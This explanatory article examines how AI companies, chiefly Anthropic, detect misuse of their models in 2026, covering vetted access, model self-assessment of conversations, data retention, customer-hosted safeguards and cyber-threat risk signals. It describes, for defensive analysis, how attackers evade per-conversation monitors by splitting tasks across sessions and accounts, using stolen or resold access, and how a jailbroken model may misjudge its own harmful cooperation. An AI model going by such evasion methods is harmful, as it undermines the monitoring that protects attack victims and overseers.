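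Being denied access to AI models can put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers don't need anyone's approval to use whatever models they can get. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. The two companies now help decide which security firms have that access.

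Anthropic offers a partial way around this for companies that need to check their own code. Its enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their software through a product called Claude Security, which suggests patches for people to review. Anthropic announced the option for Mythos 5 in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and the product now runs on Mythos 5.2. Customers benefit from the model's skill but can't ask it for anything else. Biology research is probably too varied for a product this narrow to replace direct access.

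Researchers with a specific project can sometimes ask for an exemption. In its call for grant applications on rare diseases, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". That is too uncertain for a scientist planning a year's work. If the companies published how many people apply for access, how many they accept and how long a decision takes, researchers could plan accordingly and outsiders could see which groups are repeatedly turned away.

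### How vetted accounts can be misused

A real scientist can have bad intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Vetting can confirm that an applicant works at a laboratory but gives little indication of what the applicant will do there next year. Other people can also misuse an honest user's account if it is stolen or carelessly shared, which is a good reason for OpenAI to require stronger login security.

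A hypothetical example shows how good the vetting has to be. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 plans serious misuse, and vetting rejects 90% of these applicants and 20% of honest ones. About one accepted user in 80,000 then plans misuse, one-eighth of the rate among applicants. But if the ordinary safeguards miss 5% of harmful requests and the looser safeguards for accepted users allow all of them, each malicious user is 20 times as likely to succeed with a given request. The risk per account is therefore 20/8, or 2.5, times what it would be with no vetting and ordinary safeguards.

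The programme could still be worthwhile, because it may have only a few thousand users and their work may save lives. Its operator can also monitor them far more closely than the general public. OpenAI keeps the most dangerous requests blocked for its trusted users and continues to watch their traffic, which reduces the factor of 20. Narrow permissions reduce it too. A team that studies plant viruses doesn't need help with human ones, so its account can be limited to plant work, which makes the account less useful to a thief.

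Monitoring depends on someone being able to see the conversations, and Anthropic has made a concession on this to business customers. Mythos models normally require 30 days of data retention. Under its new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's own storage, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets and patient records. It should also work well against an outsider who steals an account, or a single dishonest employee whose colleagues review the alerts. It works badly if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the people responsible would also be reviewing the alerts.

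Until that system is ready, eligible customers of the Cyber Verification Program who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may therefore have no conversations to search from some of the users with the loosest cyber safeguards if it later learns of a new kind of attack.

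## Finding new kinds of misuse in live traffic

A safety classifier mostly catches the kinds of misuse its designers thought of. To find other kinds, an operator has to search the conversations its classifiers let through, and there are far too many for people to read. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had its models do a first reading. Anthropic can search only as far back as it keeps conversations, and some of its business customers did not want it to keep any.

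### How self-assessment works

After each of Claude's answers, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction that asks the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a brief assessment. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, list five things it records, shown here with an invented example:

| What Claude records | Invented example |
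|---|---|
| Whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request | Yes |
| The kind of harm | Fraud |
| A priority score for human review | 7 out of 10 |
| Whether Claude refused | No |
| One sentence on what led to the assessment | The user wants 40 dating profiles that all lead to one payment page |

The method adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token so far in its KV cache, and it can reuse them for the assessment. In a 50,000-token conversation, a 40-token instruction and a 60-token assessment would add only 100 tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to process all 50,000. The saving in money is proportionally smaller than the saving in tokens, because a small classifier does much less computation per token than Claude.

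A probe takes even less compute, but it produces only a score. An analyst can sort thousands of the model's one-sentence explanations by subject and notice, for example, that hundreds mention dating profiles, whereas statistical alarms on classifier scores show only that the traffic has changed. The assessments should also improve whenever Anthropic releases a better model, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it. Their error rates will change too, so the operator has to measure them again after each release.

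### What 78% agreement measures

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier (a language model given written instructions for classifying conversations). At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These figures measure how well a check that uses little compute can replace one that uses more, but not how much misuse either one finds. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 60. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 60, it catches about 47. It might catch none of the other 40, if both methods have the same blind spots, or all of them. Its true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 47% to 87% with the same published figure of 78%.

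The false positive rate could be misleading in the other direction. If the stronger classifier also decided which conversations were harmless, any misuse that only self-assessment noticed would count as a false positive, even though the method is meant to find such cases. People would have to read a sample of the disagreements to find out how many were real misuse.

A false positive rate of 1% also gives reviewers a lot to read. In the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, the existing classifier misses five harmful ones. If self-assessment flags four of those five along with 1% of the harmless exchanges, reviewers must read about 25,000 flagged exchanges for each harmful one they find. That is 80 times fewer than if they read exchanges at random, but still far too many, so they need the priority score to decide where to start. Catching four of the five is also optimistic,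 because an exchange that got past one classifier is probably harder than average for the next.

### The misuse it found, and whether a model can judge itself

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This is better evidence for the method than the agreement figures, because a comparison with another classifier can't show that self-assessment finds new misuse.

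Self-assessment has also reportedly helped to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. The most useful conversations for this purpose are those that Claude flags but an existing classifier does not. If a reviewer confirms that such a conversation is harmful, the operator has a labelled example, from real traffic, of harm that the classifier missed. Such examples are otherwise very hard to get.

One objection to self-assessment is that the model is judging its own work. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that a small separate classifier may capture less of a conversation's context, but it is isolated from whatever led the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak has led Claude to treat a harmful task as legitimate, Claude's assessment may well repeat that error.

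The second question is still useful, because models sometimes answer requests that they would label harmful if asked directly, and self-assessment can catch those. An operator can measure how serious the problem is by running self-assessment on successful jailbreaks from red-teaming and counting how many it flags. The test should exclude attempts that Claude refused, because Karne found that monitors catch those more easily.

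O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override. Anthropic already treats self-assessment as one layer among several, and Zhang and colleagues call each assessment preliminary. The assessment comes after the model's answer, so it can't undo the harm from a single dangerous reply, but it is more useful against misuse that continues for days or weeks.

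### From single questions to long tasks and many accounts

This longer kind of misuse is becoming more common. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes AI's role in cyber misuse as moving "from assistant to orchestrator". Criminal groups and politically motivated hackers now run similar campaigns.

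A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has trouble with such tasks because many of the steps are routine. An agent that lists the accounts on a company's network could be working for the company's own administrator. Self-assessment helps because Claude can judge the whole conversation. But an attacker can split the stages across sessions or accounts so that no single conversation contains the whole attack.

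Operators can look for suspicious groups of accounts instead of single accounts. If honest accounts trigger an average of 0.5 cyber flags a month, at random, about 1.4% of them will have at least three in a given month by chance, or more than 14,000 in a million. Ten accounts with three flags each, all paid for with one card, are much stronger evidence of misuse than one account with three flags. Ten honest accounts would have five flags in total on average, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a trillion.

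Real flags aren't random, however. Ten employees of a security company might share a payment card and trigger 30 flags in an ordinary week. The calculation rules out chance as the explanation for the pattern, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

### Which signs of a dangerous user lasted

Investigators need a way to decide which accounts to examine first. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) tested several signs commonly used for this on 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

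| Sign | What Anthropic found | Is it still useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different techniques | About 16 for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled | Hardly |
| Product used (chat, Claude Code or direct developer access) | No correlation with risk | No |
| Stage of the attack | Higher-risk users relied on AI more for difficult work inside a network they had already entered | Yes, but less and less |
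| Software built around the model | Higher-risk users built systems that link the stages of an attack with little human input | Yes, the most lasting sign |

The number of techniques an attacker used was once evidence of their skill, because people had to learn each one. Now the model can supply them. Anthropic gave the 2025 espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100, but the attackers used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk users. In the terms used earlier for drift, p(y|x) has changed, and the same observed behaviour is now weaker evidence of how dangerous a user is.

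The stage of an attack is becoming a less useful sign of a user's skill, because less skilled users are moving to the later stages too. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% over the period, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Between the first and second six months, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection could explain part of that increase, since the data include only users whom Anthropic caught and could study in enough detail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the most capable attackers may deliberately avoid Anthropic's models, so the data probably understate what they do.

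Software that links the stages of an attack may not stay a reliable sign for long either. When Anthropic's data ended in March 2026, the higher-risk users were designing such systems themselves. Ready-made versions have since spread, and people with little skill can download them. Professional testers use them too, so an operator has to know whether the user has permission to attack the target. ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of automation when Anthropic published its analysis, and the company was discussing possible changes with MITRE.

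### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of conversations

An operator can link sessions and accounts only if it keeps conversations long enough to compare them. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, which meant Anthropic ran automated checks on each prompt and answer and then discarded the text. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required these customers to let it keep their conversations with these models for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

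Anthropic justified the rule by saying that the new models are more capable and that people can use some of their capabilities for both benign and malicious purposes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds a more specific reason, that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. Some attackers also use login details stolen from a business customer. Their requests then come from a trusted account, and the operator may need a record of that account's normal activity to notice that they are unusual. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

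Thirty days is enough for some investigations but not others. If Anthropic learns of a new attack method six weeks after criminals first used it, the earliest conversations will already have been deleted. If someone working on a weapon makes one revealing request a week, only four or five of those requests will be in storage at any time, and Anthropic assumed in its 2025 planning that such projects could take months. Keeping conversations longer would help investigators, but it would also let a thief or a dishonest employee read more private text.

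Many regulated businesses could not easily accept even 30 days of data storage. Some handle legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Letting Anthropic store their data would also have required them to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

### Keeping the conversations in the customer's cloud

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The company opened a public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported. Customers can choose to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys, and have Anthropic's review fully automated. With all three options, the arrangement compares with the earlier ones like this:

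| | Zero data retention | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are kept | Nowhere, after an automated check | With Anthropic | In the customer's own cloud account |
| What automated checks can examine | Each interaction separately | Patterns across time and accounts | Patterns in a rolling window of the customer's traffic |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Nobody, once the text is gone | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer's staff |

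The automated checks look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login details. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. According to The Stack, a technology news site, customers can also set their own retention periods, and OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan.

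Customers also have to review the flags, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they will have to staff this work themselves. Customers may do some of it better than Anthropic would. A bank's security team can check within minutes whether it hired the person testing its network, and it can cancel a stolen password immediately. But the same team may have nobody who can tell whether a question about a biological virus is dangerous.

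Anthropic loses most of what its own reviewers would have learned. The reviewers can't read the flagged conversation, so they don't know whether the flag was correct unless the customer tells them. They can't add a confirmed miss to the classifier's training data, or notice that a false positive at one hospital has the same cause as false positives at ten others. An attacker who uses stolen accounts at three companies might look like a small problem at each of them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether its automated systems can compare traffic from different customers.

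A customer could give Anthropic some of this information without sharing any conversations, by reporting only the kind of harm, the date and whether its reviewer agreed with the flag. Anthropic could then notice if false positives had doubled at many customers after an update, or if one kind of misuse was spreading. It would still need a few customers to share actual examples to retrain a classifier.

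### Attackers who use other models

Attackers can avoid Fable 5's safeguards by using Anthropic's other models. In the cases in Anthropic's September report, they used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case that involved a Fable or Mythos model was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission. This may mean that the stronger safeguards kept attackers away. But Fable 5 launched only in June and was offline for 19 days, so customers could use it for little more than two of the nine months that the report covers. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are weak evidence of how often people misuse each model.

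Other attackers leave altogether. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described attacks using software, originally built for authorised testing, that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them. The centre said attacks had become cheaper largely because such tools were widely available, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

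The developer of an open model can't monitor attackers who run it on their own computers. Open models can also do much of the work these attackers need. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in January 2026. Kimi was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those two models had come out less than three months earlier, and stronger open models have followed Kimi. For cyber misuse, safeguards on a leading model therefore mainly keep attackers from using abilities that open models don't yet have.

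Resold access is different because the requests still reach the AI company. The reseller buys or steals access to a model and sells it to people the company may already have banned. Many customers can share one account, which makes a system that judges users by their history less reliable. If 50 people share an account and two of them are planning attacks, the account may look like it belongs to a busy software firm. Self-assessment could still flag the two people's conversations, since it doesn't depend on who owns the account.

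A fall in the number of banned accounts is therefore hard to interpret. Attackers may have given up, found a way to avoid detection, or moved to an open model. Victims' reports help distinguish between these explanations because they include attacks that no AI company noticed. Measured by these reports, AI-assisted attacks were increasing in the autumn of 2026.

Martin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. The attackers' tools are easy to detect for now because they make so many attempts, though the centre warns that future versions may be stealthier. If the attacker used a hosted model, the AI company can use the victim's records of those attempts to search its stored conversations for the same targets and times, provided it hears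 from the victim before deleting the conversations.
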